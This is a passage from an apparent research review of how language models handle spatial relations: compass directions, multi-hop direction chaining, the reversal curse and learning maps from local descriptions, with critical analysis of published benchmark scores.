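| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of one of the eight directions | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

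GPT-3 did as well in rotated worlds as in the true one, so it was not just recalling where the words usually go. In random worlds it scored only 0.08, well below the 0.20 that elimination would achieve, probably because it repeated labels from the prompt, which are never right in this test. This low score doesn't fully rule out elimination in the other worlds, because the disorderly examples might have kept GPT-3 from using it in the random ones.

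The GPT-2 models scored close to the guess rate, but they were not really guessing directions. The smallest one often answered with words like "the" or "world", and across all of Patel and Pavlick's tests it gave a word of the right kind only 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3.

### How good was GPT-3's score?

Patel and Pavlick counted an answer as right if it matched part of the correct name, so "south" earned full credit for south-west. This raises the score a model can get by guessing. If a test has equal numbers of south, west and south-west grids, a random choice among the eight names is right one time in eight for the first two and three times in eight for the third. The average is

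(1/8 + 1/8 + 3/8) / 3 = 20.8%,

which is much closer to GPT-3's 0.30 than the stated guess rate of 0.13.

Their appendix repeats the test with exact-match scoring. The table compares GPT-3's scores under both scoring rules and includes an easier test in which the prompt shows all eight directions and only the grid is new.

| Directions in the prompt | Scoring | True world | Rotated worlds | Random worlds |
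|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | partial match | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| all eight | exact match | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| tested ones missing | partial match | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| tested ones missing | exact match | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Requiring an exact match made little difference to GPT-3's score when the prompt showed every direction, so GPT-3 could usually give its answer in the required form. When the prompt left out the tested directions, requiring an exact match cut its score by two thirds. GPT-3 probably often answered "south" or "west" for south-west, although Patel and Pavlick write that large models did not give such half-answers in practice.

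Under exact match, GPT-3 did no better than random guessing. The evidence that it used the structure of the compass is that it scored higher than it did in random worlds, by 22 points under partial match but only five under exact match. GPT-3 seems to have been able to place the missing directions roughly but not name them reliably. It was also far from perfect when no directions were missing, so part of its difficulty was with reading the grids.

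In another test, the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, and the models had to label the four intercardinals. GPT-3 scored 0.12, and Patel and Pavlick concluded that models cannot form two-part directions without seeing any in the prompt. The training data in Experiment 11 of the compass study may also have lacked the intercardinals.

However, the score is hard to interpret. If "north" counts as right for north-east, a model that picks one of the four shown words at random would score 0.50. Either GPT-3 nearly always picked the wrong words, or Patel and Pavlick scored this test more strictly.

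### Changing the axes

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested whether models could use an altered compass when given a full description of it. Each of the 100 problems describes a room with three objects against different walls, such as a chair on the east side, and asks for the objects' coordinates. The prompt defines all four directions as vectors. In the default compass, north is (0, −1) and south is (0, 1), because many graphics programs measure the vertical coordinate downwards.

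They then swapped two opposite directions, rotated all four, or permuted them at random. No direction is missing here, so even the random version is solvable, unlike a random world in Patel and Pavlick's test.

The table shows the percentage of rooms in which a model placed all three objects correctly when told to reason step by step. Guessing would score about 17%.

| Axes | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM 2 |
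|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 98 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| north and south swapped | 71 | 66 | 50 | 95 |
| east and west swapped | 23 | 36 | 71 | 80 |
| rotated by 90° | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| rotated by 180° | 9 | 29 | 49 | 91 |
| rotated by 270° | 13 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| permuted at random | 13 | 22 | 39 | 54 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model on the default axes, but its accuracy fell the most when they changed. It restated the new axes correctly every time but often failed to apply them. With east and west swapped, it placed 57% of individual objects correctly. A model that ignored the swap would get about 50%, because the swap doesn't affect objects to the north or south.

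Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on the default axes from 79% to 98%, but lowered its score on the random axes from 34% to 13%. The extra steps may have given it more chances to revert to the usual meanings.

PaLM 2 was an exception, improving when north and south changed places. The swap puts north at (0, 1), the usual convention in mathematics and in some plotting software. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models do better on conventions that are more common in their pretraining text.

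Rotation didn't hurt GPT-3 but badly hurt the much stronger GPT-4. One possible reason is that GPT-3 scored only 0.30 in the true world, so its score had less room to fall. The tasks also differ in how strongly pretraining favours the usual answer. When Patel and Pavlick gave the models a grid with no examples, the models tended to continue with more grids instead of direction words, so pretraining probably favoured the usual direction word only weakly. A model trained on a lot of graphics code has probably learned a much stronger link between east and (1, 0).

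Examples might have helped GPT-4 overcome such habits. Wu and colleagues found that sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy at base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%, but they did not try this with directions.

### Newer models

These results are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on a related problem. Its task also requires a model to learn a layout and a direction of movement from its prompt, though the paper did not repeat either of the older tests.

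In this experiment, each cell of a hidden grid holds an unrelated word. The prompt contains a long random walk through neighbouring cells, written as a list of their words, followed by at most ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. It can't copy the answer from the walk, because the walk never jumps two cells. The walk also doesn't establish which way is down, because a rotated grid would produce the same sequences. The model has to infer the direction from the examples, as in a rotated world.

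The open models, which included Gemma 3 versions with 4 to 27 billion weights, reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid and did worse on larger ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Lepori and colleagues then gave the two Gemini models the coordinates of every word, and both reached the maximum score. The models could therefore infer the movement rule from examples, but they had difficulty reconstructing the grid from the walk and then using it. Patel and Pavlick print the whole grid, which removes that difficulty, so a current frontier model would probably do far better than GPT-3 on their test.

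### Sixteen or 400 compass questions in the prompt

Andreakis and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting in all eleven of their experiments. They gave the original Gemma 3 1B either 16 or 400 solved questions from an experiment's training data, then tested it on the same questions as the fine-tuned model. The 400 examples took up about 14,000 tokens. These are some of the results, as percentages:

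| Experiment | Examples drawn from | No examples | 16 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T1 only | 7.35 | 3.75 | 12.79 |
| 3 | T1, T3 and T5 | 8.33 | 8.51 | 11.08 |
| 5 | questions without one of the answers | 4.58 | 10.14 | 6.53 |
| 8 | 80% of the questions for each direction | 6.94 | 5.73 | 21.44 |
| 10 | everything except "She is" | 7.40 | 2.60 | 9.79 |
| 11 | questions without "north-east" and "south-west" | 3.82 | 0.21 | 3.47 |

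The best score in any experiment was 21.44%, well below the 33.3% that simply repeating the side would earn on the whole benchmark.

With 400 examples, the model often gave the same answer, even though the examples were balanced across the possible answers. It answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions in Experiment 2, and "west" to 1,868 of the 2,880 in Experiment 3. Always giving one answer would score 12.5% in both tests, close to the model's actual scores. As Andreakis and colleagues recognise, the model's higher score with 400 examples than with 16 in Experiment 2 is therefore not evidence of better spatial reasoning.

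They explain the drop to 3.75% with 16 examples in Experiment 2 differently, arguing that the model learned a rigid shortcut from T1 that the other templates invert. But only T5 and T6 invert the T1 rule, so a model using the shortcut would have scored 60%. The fine-tuned model did learn the shortcut, while the prompted model apparently learned no useful rule.

#### The missing directions

Experiment 11 had the lowest score, 0.21%, which Andreakis and colleagues attribute to the missing directions. The model may have limited itself to the answers in its examples, none of which could be right in this test. Or it may have had a favourite answer here too. Always answering "south" would score zero on a test where south is never correct. They do not report the answer counts for this experiment, which would help to decide between these two explanations.

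Missing answers do not always have this effect. In Experiment 5, the model gave the missing answer correctly 73 times out of 720 after seeing 16 examples, more than twice as often as without examples. The word for that direction still appeared in questions, which may have helped.

The choice of examples also seems to matter a lot. Giving the model 16 examples lowered the score in Experiments 8 and 10, even though both included every direction. Across the six experiments that left out no template or direction, the scores with 16 examples ranged from 2.60% to 11.98%. A fall of a few points in Experiment 11 could therefore have little to do with the missing directions. Repeating each test with several random sets of examples would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

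Andreakis and colleagues also describe the examples incompletely. They say they took equal numbers for all eight answers from each experiment's training data, but this is impossible in Experiments 5 and 11, where the training data lack at least one answer.

### Would a larger model do better?

Andreakis and colleagues conclude that prompting is not enough for this kind of generalisation and that fine-tuning is strictly necessary. Their evidence supports this only for Gemma 3 1B with short answers. It does not extend to other models of that size, since Llama 3.2 1B scored 21.88% with no examples, slightly more than Gemma's best result with 400 examples.

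Some much larger models, such as o1, solve most compass questions without examples or fine-tuning. Patel and Pavlick also found a large difference between GPT-3 and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, although they tested no models of sizes in between. But larger models don't always do better when the prompt contradicts pretraining, as GPT-4's results with altered axes show.

Results on reversed labels are also mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 1 to 12 billion weights examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews labelled negative. After eight such examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the reversed labels on 52.6% of one set of film reviews and the normal ones on the rest, so it had not learned a consistent reversal. Earlier work that Krishna Kumar cites found that only very large models could learn reversed labels. However,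 *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion weights did so on some tasks, so a small model can evidently learn some new associations from a prompt.

The form of the examples may matter as much as the size of the model. The examples in the compass study gave only the final answer, and the instructions told the model to do the same. *Grid Spatial Understanding* reports that one well-written example with its reasoning helped more on grid navigation than several with only the answer. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that adding more examples often lowered accuracy on larger mazes and in longer prompts. One example explaining why the lake is west of its east shore might therefore help Gemma more than 400 examples that give only the answer.

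### What do prompting and fine-tuning each test?

A prompt tests whether a model can recognise a task from a few examples and apply what it has already learned. A correct answer for a direction missing from the examples suggests that the model had already learned how the directions relate. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the relation but misread the task, lost track of a long prompt or copied an answer from the examples.

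Fine-tuning can teach a rule that the model could not pick up from a prompt, but it can also teach the model to avoid certain answers. A fine-tuned model's failure on a missing direction therefore doesn't prove that the original model lacked the necessary knowledge.

The two methods also used very different amounts of data in the compass study. In most experiments, fine-tuning used thousands of questions, each five times, while the prompt held at most 400. The amounts were closest in Experiment 2, where fine-tuning on 960 questions reached 58.73%, compared with 12.79% for 400 examples in the prompt. The amount of data therefore probably does not explain the whole difference.

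A fairer comparison would fine-tune Gemma on exactly the 400 questions from its prompt. Running the same prompts on a larger Gemma 3 model would then help separate the limits of prompting from those of a small model.

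## Can a model chain directions over more steps than it has practised?

Each COSIT-CD question requires at most one spatial operation. In other tests, a model must combine several familiar directions to work out where the last place in a chain lies relative to the first. Models from 2024 and 2025 usually lost accuracy quickly as the chains grew, even at lengths for which they had seen worked examples. Some of that loss comes from the way the tests present the chains.

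### Adding up the steps

Suppose a mill is north-east of a school, a church is west of the mill, and an inn is north of the church. On a grid where neighbouring places are one cell apart, north-east means one cell east and one cell north. That is (1, 1), without the scaling to length one used earlier. The route from the school to the inn is

(1, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0, 2).

The signs of the total's two numbers give the direction. Here the first number (east) is zero and the second (north) is positive, so the inn is due north of the school.

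Chaining directions can be harder when a story states a relation backwards ("the mill is east of the church") or gives its sentences out of order. The answer also depends on the places being equally spaced. If the mill were a mile east of the school and the church only a few metres west of the mill, the inn would be north-east of the school.

### Why some pairs have several answers

A composition table lists, for every pair of relations, what can follow when no distances are given. These are some entries for places treated as points:

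| x from y | y from z | x from z |
|---|---|---|
| north | north | north |
| north | east | north-east |
| north-east | west | north-west, north or north-east |
| north-east | south-west | any direction, or the same place |

The result is uncertain whenever one step goes east and the other west, or one goes north and the other south, because it depends on which step is longer. With eight directions and "same place", the table of two-step combinations has 81 entries. Of these, 49 have one possible result, 28 have three, and 4 have all nine.

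The rules change again when the places have a size. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (2024), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, identifies six properties of the objects, relations and context that are crucial to which rules apply.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?* (Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used a table that lists the possible results of combining two directions between regions. For example, if a park is west of a town and the town is north of a wide lake, the park may be north-west of the lake or directly north of it. If all three were points, only north-west would be possible. Only 25 of the table's 81 pairs of directions have a single result.

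Seven reasoning models were each asked for all 81 entries three times. Each entry's score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of relations in both the model's answer and the right answer, divided by the number in either. The table gives the average for four models, as a percentage. The anonymised prompt still defined the relations but replaced their names.

| Model | With definitions | Anonymised | Without definitions |
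|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.66 | 62.56 | 21.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.83 | 86.14 | 21.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4 | 30.25 | 19.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 89.13 | 68.00 | 16.6 |

With definitions, o3 made two mistakes in 243 answers. In one, it answered only "north-west" to a question like the one about the park, an answer that would have been right for points.

The models probably misunderstood the question, because a lack of prior knowledge of this system doesn't explain scores as low as those in the last column. A model that used the ordinary table for points would score 79%, and one that listed all nine relations every time would score 31%. Gardelakos and colleagues conclude from the same column that the models had no prior knowledge of the system, which may also be true.

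### Training on short chains

StepGame, which Shi, Zhang and Lipani introduced in 2022, is the best-known test of longer chains. Each question gives a short story about objects on a grid and asks how two of them are related. According to Cohn and Blackwell, the questions require one to ten steps and express some relations as clock positions, such as "three o'clock". One known flaw is that a ten-step story can contain a shorter route to the answer. Another, which Cohn and Blackwell note, is that some of the sentence templates contained errors.

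Andreakis and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a composition table, which contains only two-hop problems, and tested it on StepGame. The model's score rose from 14.17% to 18.43%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The models fine-tuned on compass questions all stayed close to the original score, so the gain is probably more than random variation between training runs.

The improvement is still too small to show that the model learned to chain directions. If the test had equal numbers of questions at each length from one to ten hops, a model that solved every one-hop question and guessed the rest would score 20%. Andreakis and colleagues do not break the score down by length, so the improvement could have come entirely from the shortest questions.

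They had also fine-tuned another copy of Gemma on StepGame's one- and two-hop questions. A more direct test would have been to run that copy on StepGame's three- to ten-hop questions, which would have shown whether practice on short chains extends to longer ones.

### How DecompSR controls the length of a chain

McPheat and colleagues designed *DecompSR* partly to fix StepGame's problem with shortcuts. Their program generates a random walk that never revisits a grid cell. It writes one sentence for each step, choosing from about 20 templates per direction, and asks about two of the objects. Answering a ten-hop question therefore requires all ten sentences.

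The program can change one feature of a story while keeping the others fixed:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 10, 20, 50 or 100 hops |
| Direction words | English, Hindi, Swedish or invented |
| Object names | codes, people's names, British cities or invented |
| Sentence order | in order or shuffled |
| Irrelevant sentences | absent or present |

The usual prompt gave the models five solved examples, with one, three, five, seven and ten hops, without any fine-tuning on these stories. Each model then answered 200 questions of each length, with the sentences shuffled. Guessing would score about 0.125.

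| Hops | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

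GPT-5 did best overall. It and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored well above chance at ten hops, but their accuracy dropped sharply by fifty and approached chance at a hundred.

For most of these models, unfamiliar length was not the main problem. GPT-4o's score had already fallen to 0.21 at ten hops, even though its prompt included a solved ten-hop example. It scored 0.17 without any examples, so the examples made little difference.

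Accumulating errors don't explain GPT-4o's decline either. If it read each sentence correctly 99% of the time and always combined the directions correctly, it would score about 0.98 at two hops, not 0.60. The additional errors appear as soon as there are two directions to combine.

### An unstated distance

One possible cause is that the prompt omits the distances between objects. In a two-hop question that DeepSeek R1 got wrong, one object is directly below another, and a third is up and to the right of the lower one. On the grid, the third object is level with the top one, so the expected answer is "right". DeepSeek R1 answered "upper-right", which is also possible if the distances can vary.

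This ambiguity affects 24 of the 56 possible two-step walks, or 43% if every direction is equally likely at each step. Each of these walks has three possible answers when the distances are unknown. A model that solved all the others and chose at random among the three would score 71%. At two hops without examples, o1 scored 71% and DeepSeek R1 scored 67%. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that some models reasoned correctly about a slightly different problem.

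When its prompt included the five examples, o1 replied more often that the answer could not be determined, and its score at five hops fell from 0.47 to 0.21. McPheat and colleagues count these replies as wrong because a logic solver can always find the answer. But the solver's rules include the one-cell distance, which the models must infer from the examples.

The ambiguity can't account for the whole decline. DeepSeek R1 also gave some answers that would be wrong whatever the distances, and o4-mini's score of 0.83 at two hops suggests that it usually treated the steps as equal in length. Adding "neighbouring objects are one cell apart" to the prompt would show how much of the decline comes from the ambiguity.

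### Finding the next link

Sentence order matters even more on long chains, at least for o4-mini. In this comparison, the examples in the prompt with ordered stories again had at most ten hops.

| Hops | In order | In order, with irrelevant sentences | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

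In *DecompSR*, o4-mini solved 69% of chains five times as long as its longest example when the sentences were in order. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can go well beyond the lengths it has been shown. When the sentences are shuffled, o4-mini has to find the next link before it can add the next direction, and that search seems to cause most of its failures at fifty hops. Ordering the sentences helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 0.20 to 0.24 at ten hops.

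Object names made little difference to either model, but changing the language sometimes did. On one-hop questions, o4-mini's accuracy was 0.99 in English and 0.95 in Hindi, but only 0.30 in Swedish. These questions use a single sentence and need no chaining, so the large gap points to a problem with the wording or the answer format.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, answering questions about written descriptions of household scenes (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*). In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about stated facts, but only about 23% of those that required it to change viewpoint. Telling it to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 points. People who took a small version of the test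 scored zero on the viewpoint questions, so a low score on them doesn't show that language models are unusually weak.

### Invented direction words

McPheat and colleagues also replaced the direction words with eight invented ones, two each for up, down, left and right. For example, "voure" and "writent" both mean right, and "meanion writent" means lower-right. The prompt shows each of the five example stories in invented words and then in ordinary English. It includes no word list, so the model has to work out the meanings by comparing the two versions.

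| Hops | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

This separates knowing a rule from attaching new words to it. GPT-4o could answer almost any one-hop question in English, so its score of 0.37 with invented words mostly reflects trouble working out what the words meant. Its score of 0.14 at two hops is weak evidence of whether it could combine the new words, because it often couldn't interpret even one.

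By contrast, o4-mini's score with invented words is about half its English score at every chain length in the table. If each invented word added a separate chance of error, the gap should widen as the chains grow. Perhaps o4-mini worked out the whole vocabulary on some questions and not on others. One could test this by checking whether its errors involve particular words.

The prompt may have lowered the scores. In the printed version, three of the 25 example sentences contradict the way the words are used elsewhere. For example, "voure" normally means right, but one sentence pairs it with the six o'clock position, which is below.

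A word list defining the invented names would make a cleaner test. When Cohn and Blackwell gave o1 invented names with definitions, its accuracy on six other systems of spatial and temporal relations barely changed. But none of those systems covered compass directions, and when Gardelakos and colleagues used anonymised definitions, every score in their table fell. Familiar names may be especially helpful for directions.

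### Leaving the chaining to a solver

A model can also avoid chaining. McPheat and colleagues asked models to translate each story into logical facts, such as `left("A", "B")`. A program called clingo then combined the facts using hand-written rules for adding directions. When another program supplied correct translations instead of a model, clingo solved every question, including those with a hundred hops.

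The table compares this method with the models' own answers. The solver results also cover stories with irrelevant sentences, which makes their test set somewhat harder.

| Hops | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver | o4-mini alone | o4-mini with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
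| 100 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The solver removes three difficulties. It adds up the directions, works regardless of sentence order, and uses rules that fix the distance between objects. The improvement therefore can't show which difficulty had held the models back.

The remaining decline seems to come from accumulating translation errors. A model that translated 99% of sentences correctly would get every sentence right in 90% of ten-hop stories, 82% of twenty-hop stories and 61% of fifty-hop stories, which is close to GPT-4o's results. It would also get every sentence right in 37% of hundred-hop stories, but GPT-4o did worse than that. The score of GPT-5.1, the newest model in this experiment, fell from 0.9 at one hop to 0.3 at a hundred.

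Smaller models tended to make syntax errors, such as leaving out the full stop that ends a fact. Larger models more often reversed two objects, omitted a fact or invented one. If a story has no irrelevant sentences, omitting a single fact breaks the chain of directions.

The method had already worked on StepGame's shorter chains. Gardelakos and colleagues report that Li, Hogg and Cohn reached perfect accuracy in 2024 by combining GPT-3 with a solver, after correcting errors in the benchmark. McPheat and colleagues had the models translate each story in a single pass. For longer stories, an obvious improvement would be to translate one sentence at a time. A program could then check that each sentence produced exactly one valid fact and ask for a new translation if it didn't.

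## Can a model infer relations between places that its training never stated?

When a prompt states a chain of relations, the model can at least look them up. It can also learn such facts in training, so that the prompt contains only a question. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Aldry is north of Benholm", about two invented villages, and never states the relation the other way round. Anyone who understands the sentence can answer these questions:

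| Question | Answer | Change from the training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which village is Aldry north of? | Benholm | wording only |
| Which village lies south of Aldry? | Benholm | direction word |
| Which village lies north of Benholm? | Aldry | order of the names |
| Which village is Benholm south of? | Aldry | both |

A model that has only linked "Aldry" to "Benholm" will answer the second question correctly, but it will also answer "Benholm" when asked what lies north of Aldry. The last two questions require the model to produce a name that always came first in training, which is surprisingly hard for language models.

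### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts gave the name first and thirty gave the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. These are the percentages of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model:

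| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For the facts that gave the name first, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Changing the model size or adding more data made no difference. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they learn facts during training, not in their ability to do the logic.

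GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues left spatial relations to future work, and direct tests are still hard to find. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal in a way that covers spatial relations. If training states A R B, the reverse is B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The inverse of "north of" is "south of", so the reverse of "Aldry is north of Benholm" is "Benholm is south of Aldry". Swapping only the names would give "Benholm is north of Aldry", which is false.

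The celebrity results may not carry over directly to places. Each description fits one person, but many villages can lie north of Benholm, so a fair test would have to ask about immediate neighbours. It could also name both villages and ask only for the direction. That might be much easier, because the model would choose among eight familiar words instead of recalling a name.

### Why does reversal fail?

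Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a transformer with a single layer. They represent each name by its own vector, and the inverse relation by the negative of the original one, just as south is the negative of north. The network's score for answer y, given name s and relation r, is

score(y) = ½ (W[y, s] + W[y, r]),

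where W[y, s] is the strength of the learned link from s to y. Training on "Aldry is north of Benholm" strengthens the link from Aldry to Benholm. The reverse question needs the link from Benholm to Aldry, which is a separate number. Ma and colleagues prove that forward training leaves the correct name tied with the other names that came first in training. The network therefore fails even though it has the opposite relation built in.

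One way to help a model infer reverse relations is to add training sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which contain no information about who is married to whom. These sentences strengthen each name's link to itself. Gradient descent favours weights with a simple overall structure, and here the simplest structure also includes the reverse links. When Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on 100 invented couples, adding these sentences raised its accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%.

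The remedy worked only when some of the added sentences took the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Such sentences train the model to give "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife, so they are less neutral than they seem. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names, and many place names have three or more tokens.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also found that names affect generalisation. When they gave each entity its own vector instead of a name made of tokens, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

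Real names may cause trouble for two reasons. A model may represent a name differently when reading it than when producing it. Learning about one name may also disturb what the model knows about similar ones, which could matter for places like Newport and Newcastle. A design that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of its name did much better, but its accuracy fell as more entities shared parts of their names.

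In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data included who was whose son, daughter or spouse, but not who was whose father or mother. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, some networks inferred the missing parent relations almost perfectly. Others failed under the same penalty, so the outcome also depended on the random seed.

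Networks can learn to reverse facts, at least when they train from scratch on thousands of other facts stated both ways. Berglund and colleagues also included facts stated both ways but saw no reversal, even after enlarging their dataset to 40,000 examples, so the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the different results.

### One fact or two?

A model that answers questions in both orders may still have learned two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated this for masking, a common remedy for failure on reverse questions that hides part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it. The study tested models that read only from left to right and models that read in both directions. Without masking, accuracy on reverse questions was near zero. The table gives the percentages with masking.

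| Facts | Left to right | Both directions | First name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial relations | 99.5 | 100 | 0 |
| comparisons between invented things | 16.7 | 60.2 | 0 |
| invented celebrities | 45.0 | 86.4 | 0 |

The comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", most resemble compass directions, since "north of" is also a comparison. They were also the hardest to reverse.

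The last column shows that masking works only if the model practises producing the name that normally comes first, which in effect trains it on the reverse question. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier often could not tell whether a change in state led to the fact's reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that the models had stored the fact and its reverse as two entries.

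This second kind of evidence is weaker. They compared the states from which a model produces its answer, and the two answers are different names, so we should expect some distance between the states even if both answers come from a shared fact. Their classifier also detects only linear patterns.

### Unseen pairs in a simulated city

A model with an internal map should be able to relate any two places on it, including pairs that never appeared together in its training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and cardinal directions between known cities and five cities identified only by codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The model could then estimate distances from the coded cities to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It also did better than a baseline when asked which country a coded city was in.

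The model did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away. All the known cities in training were at least that far away, and Treutlein and colleagues think the model had trouble giving distances outside the range it was trained on.

GPT-3.5 had already learned where the other cities were. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* by inventing a city of 100 by 100 km with 1,024 places. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on sentences giving the distance and azimuth (the direction as an angle) from one place to another, and tested it on pairs that were not in the training data.

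| Pairs used for training | Average distance error | Average azimuth error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% |

An error of 5.36% is about 7 degrees at an azimuth of 135 degrees, so the model would usually choose the correct one of eight compass directions. Xia and colleagues report only overall averages, which could hide larger errors for nearby places or particular directions.

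The model had far more information than it needed. One distance and one azimuth are enough to locate one place relative to another, so 1,023 well-chosen relations, about 0.2% of the possible pairs, would determine the whole map. If the dataset covered every pair, even the smallest training set related each place to about 400 others.

The study also made the names easy to handle by making each one a single new token. If the training data gave the relation from A to B, the test never included the relation from B to A. This was a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it means the low errors are not evidence that the model can reverse a relation.

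#### Unseen routes

In a second stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on the fastest routes through the city, written as instructions such as "go east on r₃ for 3 km". They set aside 200 places and tested routes between them.

When training included routes linking these places to the other 824, the model gave exactly the right route 83.63% of the time. The figure for Llama 3.2 1B was only 27.4%, so the result depends heavily on which model is used.

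A harder test left the 200 places out of all route training, so they appeared only in the first stage. The model never gave an exactly correct route, but it usually headed in nearly the right direction, and its routes ended about 10 km from the destination. Routes from a model that had skipped the first stage ended about 50 km away. The pairwise relations had therefore given the model a rough map that it could use for a different task.

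The model was much less able to recover from a detour. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that it had planned correctly, changed one step in each, and let it continue.

| Change | Next road was a valid choice | Distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| different road | 11.85% | 27 km |
| different distance | 58.79% | 20 km |
| opposite direction | 43.61% | 56 km |

The model recovered better at points where routes in the training data often turned. A reliable map would have helped it anywhere, so it probably relied partly on familiar stretches of route.

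### Shortest paths on other maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested models separately on two kinds of novelty, different maps and longer paths. Their maps are grids with some connections blocked. They trained small transformers from scratch on ten million random walks through all the maps, then fine-tuned them on shortest paths in only one map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, the model had to write the path as moves north, south, east or west.

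On three other maps, the models found a shortest path more than 90% of the time, provided it was no longer than those in training. The random walks had already covered these maps, although Tong and colleagues call them entirely unseen. The models had therefore learned which points were connected, and then applied the skill of finding shortest paths from one map to another. This transfer is still impressive, because the models had found no shortest paths after the random walks alone.

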